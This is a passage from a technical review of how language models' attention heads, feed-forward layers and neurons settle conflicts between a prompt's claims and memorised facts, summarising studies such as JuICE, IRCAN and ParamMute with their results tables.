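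The heads' weights partly explain these patterns. Campregher and colleagues used singular value decomposition to list the words linked to each head. The words for L20H18 were mostly about places and languages. Those for L24H5 were also geographical, and almost all concerned English-speaking Commonwealth countries. But the words for L21H7 concerned food, clothing and hobbies, which does not explain its effect on organisations.

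Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads specialise more as models grow. They compared only two models, which also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause.

Results for copying heads suggest more sharing across relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence is true but irrelevant. Using 19 kinds of relation, they searched for heads whose removal reduced the model's tendency to answer "Tokyo". The first sentence reduces the right answer's lead over "Tokyo", and they measured how much of that loss was recovered by removing heads. A score of 1 means full recovery.

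The 80 heads found using a mixture of relations scored 1.46 on average, slightly above the 1.40 for heads chosen separately for each relation. Heads that appeared in few of the separate searches scored only 0.08. Even so, a set found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. These heads promote copying, so a model could use most of them across subjects and still have more specialised heads for suppression.

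### What it means for memory to win

Suppression heads affect only the context answer, London. When the model has no strong alternative, suppressing the context answer leads it to output a word that is neither that answer nor the memorized one, as GPT-2 did on 45% of its prompts without a hint.

A model can therefore give the remembered answer because a head suppressed the answer in the prompt. Recall may add 12 points to Warsaw's score both when the model answers Warsaw and when it answers London, and the difference then depends entirely on how far a later head lowers London's score. So a rise in remembered answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model retrieved the fact more strongly, and finding the head that decided the answer doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

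Other models may favour memory over context through a different mechanism. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied how LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes both images and text, responds when a picture contradicts what it has learned. Heads that favoured the picture gave it 61% of their attention, while heads that favoured memory gave it 29%. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of head attended mainly to the contradicting word. The memory heads in LLaVA-NeXT may therefore do more to promote the remembered answer. However, 29% is still above the model's average of 22%, so some of them could be suppressing what the picture shows.

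A model can also answer incorrectly because the right answer loses score in the late layers. *CoRect* (2026) used the logit lens on questions that a model got wrong and found 154 cases in which the correct answer emerged in the middle layers but then lost to another answer. In another 128, the correct answer ranked first until the last layer. A head that suppresses any copied word could produce this pattern, but these results are not direct evidence of copy suppression because they do not identify the components responsible.

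These heads suppress copying whether the prompt is right or wrong, which matters most when the prompt is right and the model's memory is out of date. In the World Cup example, strengthening these heads would lower Spain's score just as it lowers London's, and the model would be more likely to keep answering "Argentina".

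## Components whose role changes with the prompt

Most of the experiments that identified memory heads and context heads used prompts in which a single false sentence comes just before the question. A head with a fixed role should favour the same source, memory or context, when the false text is longer or the question has a different form. Campregher and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small, where the most influential heads still favoured the same source when the opening word "Redefine" was replaced with "Repeat" or "Update". But two heads in Pythia-6.9B favoured memory for some kinds of answer and context for others. Jeripity Venkata describes memory and context as the heads' dominant functions, not their only ones.

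### From one false sentence to a whole paragraph

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues asked for the same facts under three conditions:

- With no conflict, the prompt is just an unfinished sentence, "The name of the capital city of France is".
- In a one-sentence conflict, a complete version of that sentence naming Beijing comes first.
- In a coherent conflict, a whole paragraph presents Beijing as the capital and describes its landmarks and its place in French politics and art. A question about the capital follows.

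Google's Gemma-2b answered correctly 78.1% of the time when the prompt didn't contradict the fact, 11.3% after one false sentence, and 0.2% after a false paragraph, averaged over six kinds of fact.

Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2b on capitals it could recall. In one layer at a time, they removed the attention block, the feed-forward block or both by zeroing them, and measured how the probability of the remembered answer changed. When the prompt contained no conflicting information, almost every removal lowered that probability. After one false sentence, some removals lowered it and others raised it. After a conflicting paragraph, almost every removal raised it. Across the model's 26 layers, only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block raised the probability in all three conditions when removed.

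Much of this pattern could appear even if every component always did the same job. Any damage to the model is likely to lower the probability of Paris when it is close to one and raise it when it is close to zero. The results for single heads are more informative. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after one false sentence. Each head's name gives its layer and number, and the other figures are changes in probability.

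| Answer and type of conflict | Without (8, 0) | Without (15, 6) | Without (9, 3) | Without (13, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context answer, one sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Context answer, paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Remembered answer, one sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Remembered answer, paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Removing head (9, 3) raised the probability of the context answer after one false sentence but lowered it after a paragraph. Removing head (13, 5) produced the same reversal. A limit on how high the probability could go does not explain these reversals, because removing the other two heads still raised it after a paragraph.

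The labels in this experiment are confusing because they reverse those of Yu and colleagues. Li and colleagues call all four heads "context heads" because *removing* them favours the context, and say that two of them become "memory heads" after a paragraph. Yu and colleagues used "memory head" for a head whose presence promotes the remembered answer. By that definition, all four are memory heads after one false sentence, and (9, 3) and (13, 5) become context heads after a paragraph.

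"Memory head" is a loose description of head (8, 0). Removing it after one false sentence raised the probability of the context answer by 0.18 but lowered that of the remembered answer by only 0.03; the other 0.15 came from other words. The head was mostly suppressing the context answer rather than promoting the remembered one.

The two kinds of conflict differ in more than coherence. The paragraph about France names Beijing three times instead of once and ends with an explicit question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that writing the false sentence twice made every Pythia model favour the context answer on 85% to 97% of prompts. Repetition alone might therefore change what some heads do. The experiment on Gemma-2b cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of a persuasive passage.

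### Removing several heads at once

If heads had fixed and independent roles, removing several that suppress the remembered answer should raise it more than removing one. Li and colleagues used a small part of the capitals data to find heads whose removal raised the remembered answer after a paragraph. They then removed the heads with the largest effects together and tested the model on the rest of the data.

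| Heads removed | Probability of the remembered answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

Removing ten heads worked less well than removing three, although each of the ten helped when removed alone. The probability was still far below 1, so it could have risen further. Li and colleagues suggest that removing early heads changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. A later head that originally opposed the remembered answer might now support it, and removing that head would then make the answer less likely. Self-repair could also contribute.

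This is a problem for methods such as PH3, which scores heads one at a time and then removes many together. When Li and colleagues applied PH3 to Gemma-2b, the average share of answers the model gave from memory after one false sentence rose from 11.3% to 41.1%. But its accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3% when the prompt contained nothing false, so some of the removed heads were probably needed for ordinary recall.

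### What "superposition" means here

Li and colleagues call their finding the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", or CP superposition. In interpretability research, superposition usually means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features have to overlap and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

CP superposition is a claim about what a component does for the answer. Li and colleagues define it in two different ways. At one point they say that influential heads contribute to memory and context simultaneously, so a head might add 2 points to both London and Warsaw on the same prompt. At another they say that a head's role depends on its input, so it might support London on one prompt and Warsaw on another. The reversals in Gemma-2b are evidence for the second behavior. Neither behavior requires the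 model to be short of dimensions, although a head that stores facts and also copies words would have to fit both functions into the same weights.

### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a two-stage method called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to control the model's choice even when heads change roles.

1. Using four example facts, each in all three conditions, the method strengthens and weakens every head in turn and records how the probability of the desired answer changes. It discards any head that makes the desired answer less likely in any condition. From the rest, it keeps the best 5 heads to strengthen and the best 5 to weaken, or 10 of each in larger models.
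2. The model runs once without changes, and the method saves the selected heads' outputs. The model then runs again on the same prompt. This time, the method adds a multiple of each saved output to the head's new output:

h ← h + β · h_saved

The number β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Li and colleagues chose its size using separate validation data. They compared JuICE with a version called JuNE (Just Run Once), which skips the first run and scales the current output instead: h ← h + β · h. If β is −1, JuNE removes the head.

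Suppose we want the model to answer "Warsaw", and a late head normally adds 2 points to London's lead. After the method weakens an earlier head, the late head instead reduces that lead by 1 point. JuNE with β = −1 sets the late head's contribution to 0, so this reduction is lost. JuICE subtracts the saved contribution of 2 from the new contribution of −1, which reduces London's lead by 3 points.

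The table shows how often six models gave the remembered answer after a coherent paragraph, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

| Model | Unmodified | PH3 | JuNE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
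| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

The second run helped in every model, but by only about 3 points in OLMo. After a one-sentence conflict, PH3 did slightly better than JuICE in OLMo (78.4% against 77.5%). JuNE probably outperforms PH3 partly because it chooses heads that work in all three conditions, but it can also strengthen heads, while PH3 only removes them.

JuICE can also push a model towards the context. On five tests where the prompt was the right source, it raised Llama 3 8B's average from 43.4% to 66.8%. The largest gain, from 24.5% to 75.4%, was on a task that involves completing proverbs with an unusual last word specified in the prompt. The examples used to select heads came from this same task. On NQ-Swap, the gain was smaller, from 18.5% to 35.3%.

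JuICE was less successful when the prompts were reworded. When Li and colleagues used several paraphrased templates, Llama 3 8B with JuICE gave the remembered answer after one false sentence 70.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the original wording and 1.8% for the unmodified model. They describe JuICE as highly robust to paraphrase, despite the drop of about 13 points from rewording.

These results also limit the claim that heads change roles. JuICE works only if some heads push the same way in all three conditions, and it found enough of them to change most answers. These heads weren't specific to one subject. Li and colleagues used only capitals to select the heads that favour memory, yet when a false sentence preceded questions about athletes' sports, JuICE raised the share that Gemma-2b answered from memory from 18.1% to 95.4%.

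### How training could produce a dual-purpose head

Li and colleagues also analysed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. They trained it on two tasks whose prompts end with the same trigger token, q. In the recall task, a subject appears among filler tokens, and the model has to supply the fact that belongs to it. In the copying task, q has already appeared once, followed by a token b, and the model has to repeat b. No training example contains both a subject and an earlier q.

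The head in the first layer copies information from each token to the next position, so the vector at b records that q came before it. The head in the second layer then handles both tasks. From the final q, it gives b an attention score of C₁ and the subject a score of C₂. Its W_OV matrix turns attention to b into support for b, with strength C₃, and attention to the subject into support for the stored fact, with strength C₄. When a prompt contains both, the two logits are approximately

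logit(b) = C₃ · e^C₁ / Z

logit(fact) = C₄ · e^C₂ / Z

where Z is the total that makes the attention weights sum to 1. The model gives the remembered fact if

e^C₂ · C₄ > e^C₁ · C₃

For example, if C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1 and C₃ = 1, the model chooses the fact only when C₄ is greater than about 2.7. Li and colleagues note that these strengths depend partly on the number of training examples. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that models rely more on memory for frequently mentioned countries.

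The small transformer also shows why removing two heads can fail. When copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. Without the first head, the second can no longer find the token that followed q, so it attends to the subject and supplies the fact. Removing both heads therefore also removes the fact. JuICE subtracts only what the second head contributed in the original run, so the newly recalled fact remains.

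Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can produce this second head from weights that start at zero. The head learns what to write in the first update and where to attend in the second. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions: the first layer already works perfectly, the attention is linear, the token vectors do not overlap, and each fact appears once in the training data.

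The most important simplification is that the second layer has only one head, which therefore has to do both jobs. The proof shows that training can create a dual-purpose head, but a model with hundreds of heads could use separate ones. In the small transformer, b and the subject also compete for the same head's attention. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* found competition for attention only within each kind of knowledge, which suggests that heads in larger models may not usually work this way.

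### Other formats, subjects and models

Dotsinski and colleagues tested whether the heads that Ortu and colleagues found to suppress copying also matter on other prompts and in a newer model. Because of the filtering mistake in the original data, only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 small prompts concerned facts the model had learned. The Pythia-6.9B data had the same mistake, but 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts concerned facts that model had learned.

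Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, which left 6,098 for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. The main findings still held, so the mistake does not explain them. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the two suppression heads' attention to the false word by 5 raised the share of remembered answers from 5.0% to 46.2%.

The opening word affected how well this worked. When the prompt opened with "Review" instead of "Redefine", the same change raised the share of remembered answers from 1.9% to 30.8%, and with "Validate" the share rose from 6.3% to 50.2%. GPT-2 small was also more likely to repeat the false claim after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine".

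The form of the question had a much larger effect. Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false sentence but replaced the unfinished repetition with a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Without any change to its heads, GPT-2 small then gave the remembered answer on 49.8% of prompts, slightly more than it had with strengthened heads in the original format. The comparison is approximate because the two formats were tested on different sets of facts, and both sets left out prompts on which the unmodified model gave neither answer.

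When the heads were strengthened on these questions, the model gave the remembered answer on 63.5% of the 4,329 prompts. The share is 94.0% if the 1,403 prompts on which it gave neither answer are excluded. Context answers fell by 1,996, while remembered answers rose by only 593. This fits heads that suppress copying without adding to recall.

Asking a question does not favour memory in every model. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the "Q: ... A:" form, but gave it 71.0% of the time when Fouilhé and colleagues instead repeated the start of the false sentence.

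Results also varied by subject. Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts by subject and found that more than half were about vehicles or computers. Almost all of these prompts are about who makes a product, and the product's name usually contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads led GPT-2 small to give remembered answers more often than context answers only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. The most influential heads also differed slightly in less common subjects, such as arts and entertainment.

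The same intervention had a weaker effect on a second dataset, MQuAKE, but GPT-2 small knew so few of the facts that only 228 prompts remained. On computers and electronics, remembered answers rose from 2 to 8, but the sample is too small to conclude much about that subject.

In Llama 3.1 8B, direct logit attribution showed that one head, L27H20, strongly favoured the context answer, while support for the remembered answer was spread over several heads. Dotsinski and colleagues turned off L27H20 and, separately, strengthened the two heads that most favoured memory, L28H15 and L31H14, but the share of remembered answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

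### Three explanations for the disagreement

The reversals in Gemma-2b and the weak effects in Llama could have different causes. Heads may change roles with the prompt, the behavior may depend on many heads, or the tools may fail to identify the heads responsible for it.

Research on other tasks partly supports the first explanation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different sets of connections for the same task when its template changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that connections found on one variant of a task often fail to explain the model's behaviour on another. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads whose outputs relate to the task being performed, such as naming a capital. On average, 73% of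 these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, and they produced the same outputs.

A model can have both fixed and variable heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) examined heads that copy information from long texts. Some were active in almost any context, while others responded only to certain words or contexts.

The second explanation fits the Llama results well. Dotsinski and colleagues changed only one or two heads. JuICE changed up to 20 of the 1,024 heads in the closely related Llama 3 8B, which raised the share of remembered answers after one false sentence from 11.0% to 84.2%. This suggests that the group involved is larger than two heads but still only about 2% of the total. However, JuICE can add several times a head's usual output, so the result doesn't prove that these heads normally make the choice.

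The tools may also be unreliable. Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no support for either answer in Llama's first 15 layers, and about half of the final scores appeared in the last layer. They suggest the logit lens may be missing something. Direct logit attribution also leaves out heads that act through later components.

Different tools can produce very different lists of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared attribution patching with integrated gradients and RelP on six tasks. The methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of 0.36, and the sets they selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (1 would mean identical sets). The sets that attribution patching selected for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56. Two studies may therefore identify different heads because they used different methods, even if the model works the same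 way in both.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of the prompt at a time, such as how often the false city appears. The experimenter would measure each head's direct contribution to London and to Warsaw separately, as well as the effect of removing the head:

- If a head's role depends on the prompt, its own output should switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other.
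- If many heads share the work, each should make a small but consistent contribution. The answer should shift gradually as the experimenter removes more of them, and faster than when the same number of random heads is removed.
- If direct logit attribution misses important heads, another method should find a small group that it ranked low, and removing that group should change the answer on new prompts.

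Measuring direct contributions is especially important for head (9, 3) in Gemma-2b, because Li and colleagues removed the head and measured the final probabilities, which also reflect how later components responded. The head might always gather information about France, which later heads could use to recall Paris when the prompt contains one false sentence, but to find Beijing when it contains a paragraph about France. Removing the head would then have opposite effects even though the head did the same thing in both prompts.

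*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports a head in GPT-2 small whose output stays the same while its input changes. The paper's method identifies which earlier components cause a head to attend to a particular word. It separates the incoming vectors into the parts each component added, then removes the most influential parts until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It needs only one ordinary run of the model per prompt.

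They applied it to the names task about Mary and John. Head L9H9, one of the heads that Ortu and colleagues found to favour the context answer, copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair. When the right name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The combined signals it receives in the two cases point in roughly opposite directions.

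The same method could show whether head (9, 3) and the heads after it respond to different signals when one false sentence is expanded into a paragraph. The explanation would be partial, because the method does not trace what causes a feed-forward layer to send a signal.

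## Feed-forward layers, neurons and contradictory stored facts

The experiments on heads don't show where the remembered answer comes from. A head that supplies Warsaw may store the link between Poland and Warsaw in its own weights, or it may pass on information from an earlier feed-forward layer. Feed-forward layers could also affect which answer the model gives in a conflict, for example by changing how much it relies on the passage.

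### How a feed-forward layer can store a fact

A feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = Σ_j a_j · v_j, with a_j = σ(x · k_j)

where x is the incoming vector, k_j and v_j are neuron j's key and value, and σ is the function that turns the match between x and the key into the neuron's activation, a_j. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Its activations come from a slightly more complicated formula, but the output is still a sum of value vectors.

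Suppose one key matches vectors that combine "Poland" with "capital of", and its value raises Warsaw's score by 0.5 for each unit of activation. An activation of 3 would then add 1.5 points. Training could store the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital by adjusting the key and the value together.

Dai and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a handful of neurons express each fact. They looked for the neurons that contributed most to a correct answer in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Suppressing those neurons made the answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

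The main objection is that things that are not facts would produce the same evidence. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of editing to change a model's grammar, such as whether it writes "this" or "these" before a noun. They concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns of word use, which they did not consider knowledge. A neuron that makes "Warsaw" more likely whenever the text is about Poland would pass Dai and colleagues' test without storing which city is the capital.

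One reply is that a feed-forward layer as a whole, rather than a single neuron, supplies the fact. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two attention heads, L9H8 and L10H0, carry the country's name to the final position, and a late feed-forward layer then adds a vector that points towards the capital. The logit lens shows the country emerging at layer 9 and the capital overtaking it at layer 10.

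Lv and colleagues also approximated each feed-forward layer's output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the attention heads in the same layer, plus a fixed vector. In layer 9, the weight was −0.64 for one head and +0.08 for L9H8, so the feed-forward layer cancelled much of the first head's output and slightly strengthened the country's name. A feed-forward layer can therefore change how much a head contributes, as well as add information of its own.

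This route differs from the one Geva and colleagues found, in which early feed-forward layers add information to the subject's representation and later attention heads extract the answer. In both routes, feed-forward layers contribute to recall but are not the only place where facts are stored. For example, the weights of attention head L9H8 can map some countries to their capitals on their own.

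### Neurons that respond to the context

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, searched feed-forward layers for neurons that help a model use the prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without the context and then with it. The method records each neuron's activation in both runs, v_q and v_cq.
2. With the context in the prompt, the method applies integrated gradients to one neuron at a time, in 20 steps from v_q to v_cq. The neuron's score is (v_cq − v_q) times the average of ∂P/∂v, where P is the probability of the context answer.
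3. It keeps up to 20 high-scoring neurons for each prompt, then selects those that recur in the most prompts.
4. It multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a number between 2 and 20.

Shi and colleagues needed to scale only 1 to 16 neurons. They chose the number of neurons and the multiplier on half of the data and tested on the other half. In the main test, a model must end a proverb with an unusual word, as in "Write a quote that ends in the word 'returned': Long absent, soon". The usual ending is "forgotten".

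| Model | Requested word, before and after | Usual ending, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2% → 24.7% | 35.8% → 30.3% |
| Amber 7B | 25.0% → 41.2% | 48.4% → 31.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5% → 56.1% | 51.0% → 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3% → 47.8% | 53.3% → 20.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.1% → 52.2% | 46.7% → 14.3% |

Strengthening the same number of random neurons made little difference, so which neurons are chosen matters. Most of the candidate neurons were in the top layers. In Llama 2 7B, with 14 neurons strengthened, accuracy rose until the multiplier reached 7 and then fell.

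The proverb task tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase, which is quite different from testing whether it follows a passage that contradicts a fact. Results were mixed on multiple-choice questions with a passage supporting a wrong answer. The rate at which the chat version of Llama 2 7B chose the passage's answer rose from 55.0% to 76.1% on one dataset, while the rate for Llama 2 13B went from 49.8% to 49.3% on another. Shi and colleagues suggest that the passages, which ChatGPT wrote, may contain errors that make the right neurons harder to find.

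They also report that the method rarely affects general ability, but in their own tests, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 50.7% to 36.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 23.1% to 12.4% in Llama 2 13B. Evidently, either the neurons have other functions too or the multiplier disturbs later calculations. In either case, a large gain from amplifying a neuron does not show that its normal function is to choose between sources.

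### Entropy neurons and copying

Some neurons in the last layer hardly favour any word over another. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change how evenly the model spreads its probability (its entropy). They write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so their output barely changes any word's score directly. But it makes the final vector longer, so the model's rescaling step shrinks everything else in that vector. If London leads Warsaw by 2 points and the rescaling shrinks all scores by a fifth, the lead falls to 1.6, so London still ranks first but the model is less confident.

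Earlier work had found hints that induction heads influence these neurons. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, therefore tested whether the neurons hold back copying during a conflict. They selected last-layer neurons by two measurements. One is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the neuron's alignment with each word, which should be low. The other is the share of the neuron's output that lies in the ignored directions V₀:

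ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ · w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

This should be high. The rule picked between 0.7 and 2 neurons per thousand, or 12 neurons in Phi-1.5. Each prompt stated a falsehood and then began to repeat it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The experimenters replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average and counted how many answers switched between memory and context. They did the same with 100 random sets of neurons, whose average results are in brackets.

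| Model | Answers that changed source | From neither answer to context | From memory to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying and play a significant role in the choice between memory and context. The effect of removing these neurons is tiny, though distinguishable from chance in some models. It exceeded the effect of removing random neurons for 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, but for only about 91% in Mistral 7B. In four of the five models, most of the replies that switched to the context answer had originally given neither the remembered answer nor the context answer.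 In three of those four, removing entropy neurons turned *fewer* remembered answers into context answers than removing random neurons did. Only Mistral 7B shows a clear shift from memory to context.

A small effect is expected from this mechanism, because the experiment always took the highest-scoring word, and rescaling alone cannot change which word scores highest. The neurons can change an answer only if they also slightly favour some words and the top scores are close. Entropy neurons could matter more when a program picks words at random according to their probabilities, which this experiment did not test.

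The effect also depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting the neurons in Llama 3 8B to an unusually high activation, instead of the average, changed the source of 99.5% of answers, but such an extreme value may simply have broken the model's predictions.

### Over-active layers and ignored passages

Two studies of retrieval-augmented generation examined whole layers instead of single neurons. Both looked at cases where the retrieved text is right but the model's reply contradicts it or goes beyond it.

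Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, applied the logit lens just before and just after each feed-forward layer and measured the distance between the two sets of word probabilities. They treated this distance as the amount of stored knowledge that the layer adds. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the distance in the later layers was larger for replies that people had marked as unsupported. They called the layers where the distance correlated most strongly with these unsupported replies "Knowledge FFNs". Multiplying the output of the top five by ten disturbed the model's predictions of truthful replies more than making the same change to neighbouring layers did.

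The distance measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not what information it adds. A layer that corrects grammar or suppresses a copied word would score highly too. Scores were lower when the right answer was already in the model's memory than when the model gave an unsupported reply. This is odd if the scores measure recall, although late layers may need to change a prediction less when memory and the passage both support it.

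*ReDeEP* predicts which replies are unsupported by combining these scores with a measure of how well copying heads use the passage. On one dataset, its best version reached an AUC of 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.729 for the best rival method. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.752 and 0.709. In 77.5% of the unsupported replies from Llama 2 7B, the heads had attended to the right part of the passage. The information seems to have reached the heads but not the reply, which the study suggests may be due to copy suppression. Over-active feed-forward layers could also explain this.

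Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, measured the share of neurons in each layer with an activation above zero. They compared this share between replies that agreed with the passage and replies that conflicted with it, and selected the eight layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the largest gap. The same pattern appeared in two larger models, usually between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. The researchers then set the output of those eight Llama layers to zero and trained the model to prefer the passage.

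The two groups were based on answers that the model had first given without any passage. The "unfaithful" group therefore contains questions on which the model's memory was wrong, and the gap may partly reflect poorly learned facts rather than a tendency to ignore the text. The count also does not measure how strongly each neuron fires or which words it makes more likely.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions on which the model's memory contradicted the passage.

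| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Context answers | Remembered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Selected feed-forward layers muted, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training, nothing muted | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Training, selected feed-forward layers muted | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Training, random feed-forward layers muted | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| Training, attention muted | 68.4% | 6.8% |

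Either muting or training alone achieves most of the improvement. After training, muting the selected layers lowers answers from memory by another 0.8 points and leaves answers from context unchanged. On a separate test with false passages, the full method raised answers from context by an average of 54.6 points, compared with 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning without muting.

Huang and colleagues interpret the comparison with attention as evidence that feed-forward layers are more central to recall. The difference is only 1.2 points in context answers and 0.6 in remembered ones, so it supports their claim weakly, though it gives no reason to think that feed-forward layers matter less than attention.

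### Two contradictory facts in the same weights

Pham and colleagues tested intra-memory conflicts, in which a model has stored contradictory facts, in four models using 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, the training text included a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli's university is Ukopnwm in one biography and Ohfgrgr in the other, and the prompt about him stops just after "University of".

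The models learned both versions. The average probabilities of the two names were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, and about equally close in the other three models. Across five wordings of the biography, each name came first at least once for 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL and for 65% to 69% in the others. So a change of wording can decide which stored fact the model gives, even when the prompt contains no false statement.

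The logit lens showed that the two names gained most of their probability in the last few layers, and that the attention blocks changed it more than the feed-forward blocks did. Pham and colleagues then tried to make each model switch from the contradictory name to the original one. They used cross-model patching, in which they trained a clean copy of the model on only the original biographies and inserted its internal values into the conflicted model. They patched either one whole attention layer or 30 heads chosen from any layer. Separately, they used JuICE to strengthen the 30 heads that most favoured the original name.

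They repeated the interventions on real-world conflicts from a dataset called DynamicQA. The table shows how often the model switched.

| Model | Best whole layer patched, invented / real | 30 heads patched, invented / real | 30 heads strengthened, invented / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% / 14% | 68% / 48% | 96% / 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% / 43% | 81% / 53% | 92% / 57% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% / 30% | 98% / 61% | 99% / 68% |
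| Qwen3-4B | 59% / 27% | 92% / 35% | 84% / 48% |

Every intervention worked less well on real conflicts. Real names occur many times in the original training text, in many combinations, so fewer heads support only one of the two answers. Fine-tuning on paired biographies may also store a contradiction differently from ordinary training, where conflicting statements are scattered among billions of others.

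The high success rates need some caution because the researchers chose heads separately for each prompt, using direct logit attribution to find those that already favoured each name. Strengthening a head that writes "Uk" into the output will make "Uk" more likely. The results show how to change the answer when the researchers know both candidates in advance, but they are weaker evidence that these heads normally settle the conflict.

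A search for heads that recur across people was less successful. Depending on the model, 5 to 27 heads ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people. Patching them switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real conflicts. Pham and colleagues conclude that models probably have no single circuit for handling conflicts, though they note that their search was coarse and could have missed one. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve separate facts, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. This resembles the competition between memory and context, except that both answers come from memory.

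### Is attention central, or just easier to measure?

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions targeted only attention heads and left feed-forward layers "largely unexamined", although earlier research had linked those layers to recall. They focused on attention partly because it had the larger effect in their logit-lens readings, which they took at the end of the prompt. At that position, a head's measured effect includes any information it carries forward from an earlier feed-forward layer. Patching the head transfers that information too, so the result would look the same whether the head stored the fact or only delivered it.

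Heads are also more practical to study than neurons. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so researchers can feasibly test every head separately but not every neuron. A head's attention weights show which words it uses, and neurons have no equivalent.

For context answers, the emphasis on attention partly reflects how transformers work, since only attention can move "London" from the passage to the end of the prompt. Yet IRCAN changed many of these answers by strengthening a few neurons, presumably because those neurons act on information that attention has already moved. For remembered answers, the emphasis on attention has more to do with how researchers chose to measure recall. Feed-forward layers contribute to recall in the studies that test for it, and ParamMute found little difference between muting them and muting attention in otherwise similar experiments.

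The invented biographies would allow a more direct comparison. An experimenter could copy feed-forward outputs at the person's name from the clean model into the conflicted one, and separately copy the outputs of late attention heads at the end of the prompt. If copying the feed-forward outputs alone made the model switch universities, the heads would mainly be passing on a choice made earlier. If the model switched only when the head outputs were copied, the choice between the two stored facts would still be unresolved when attention moved information to the end of the prompt.

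## Whether the model registers a conflict and reports it

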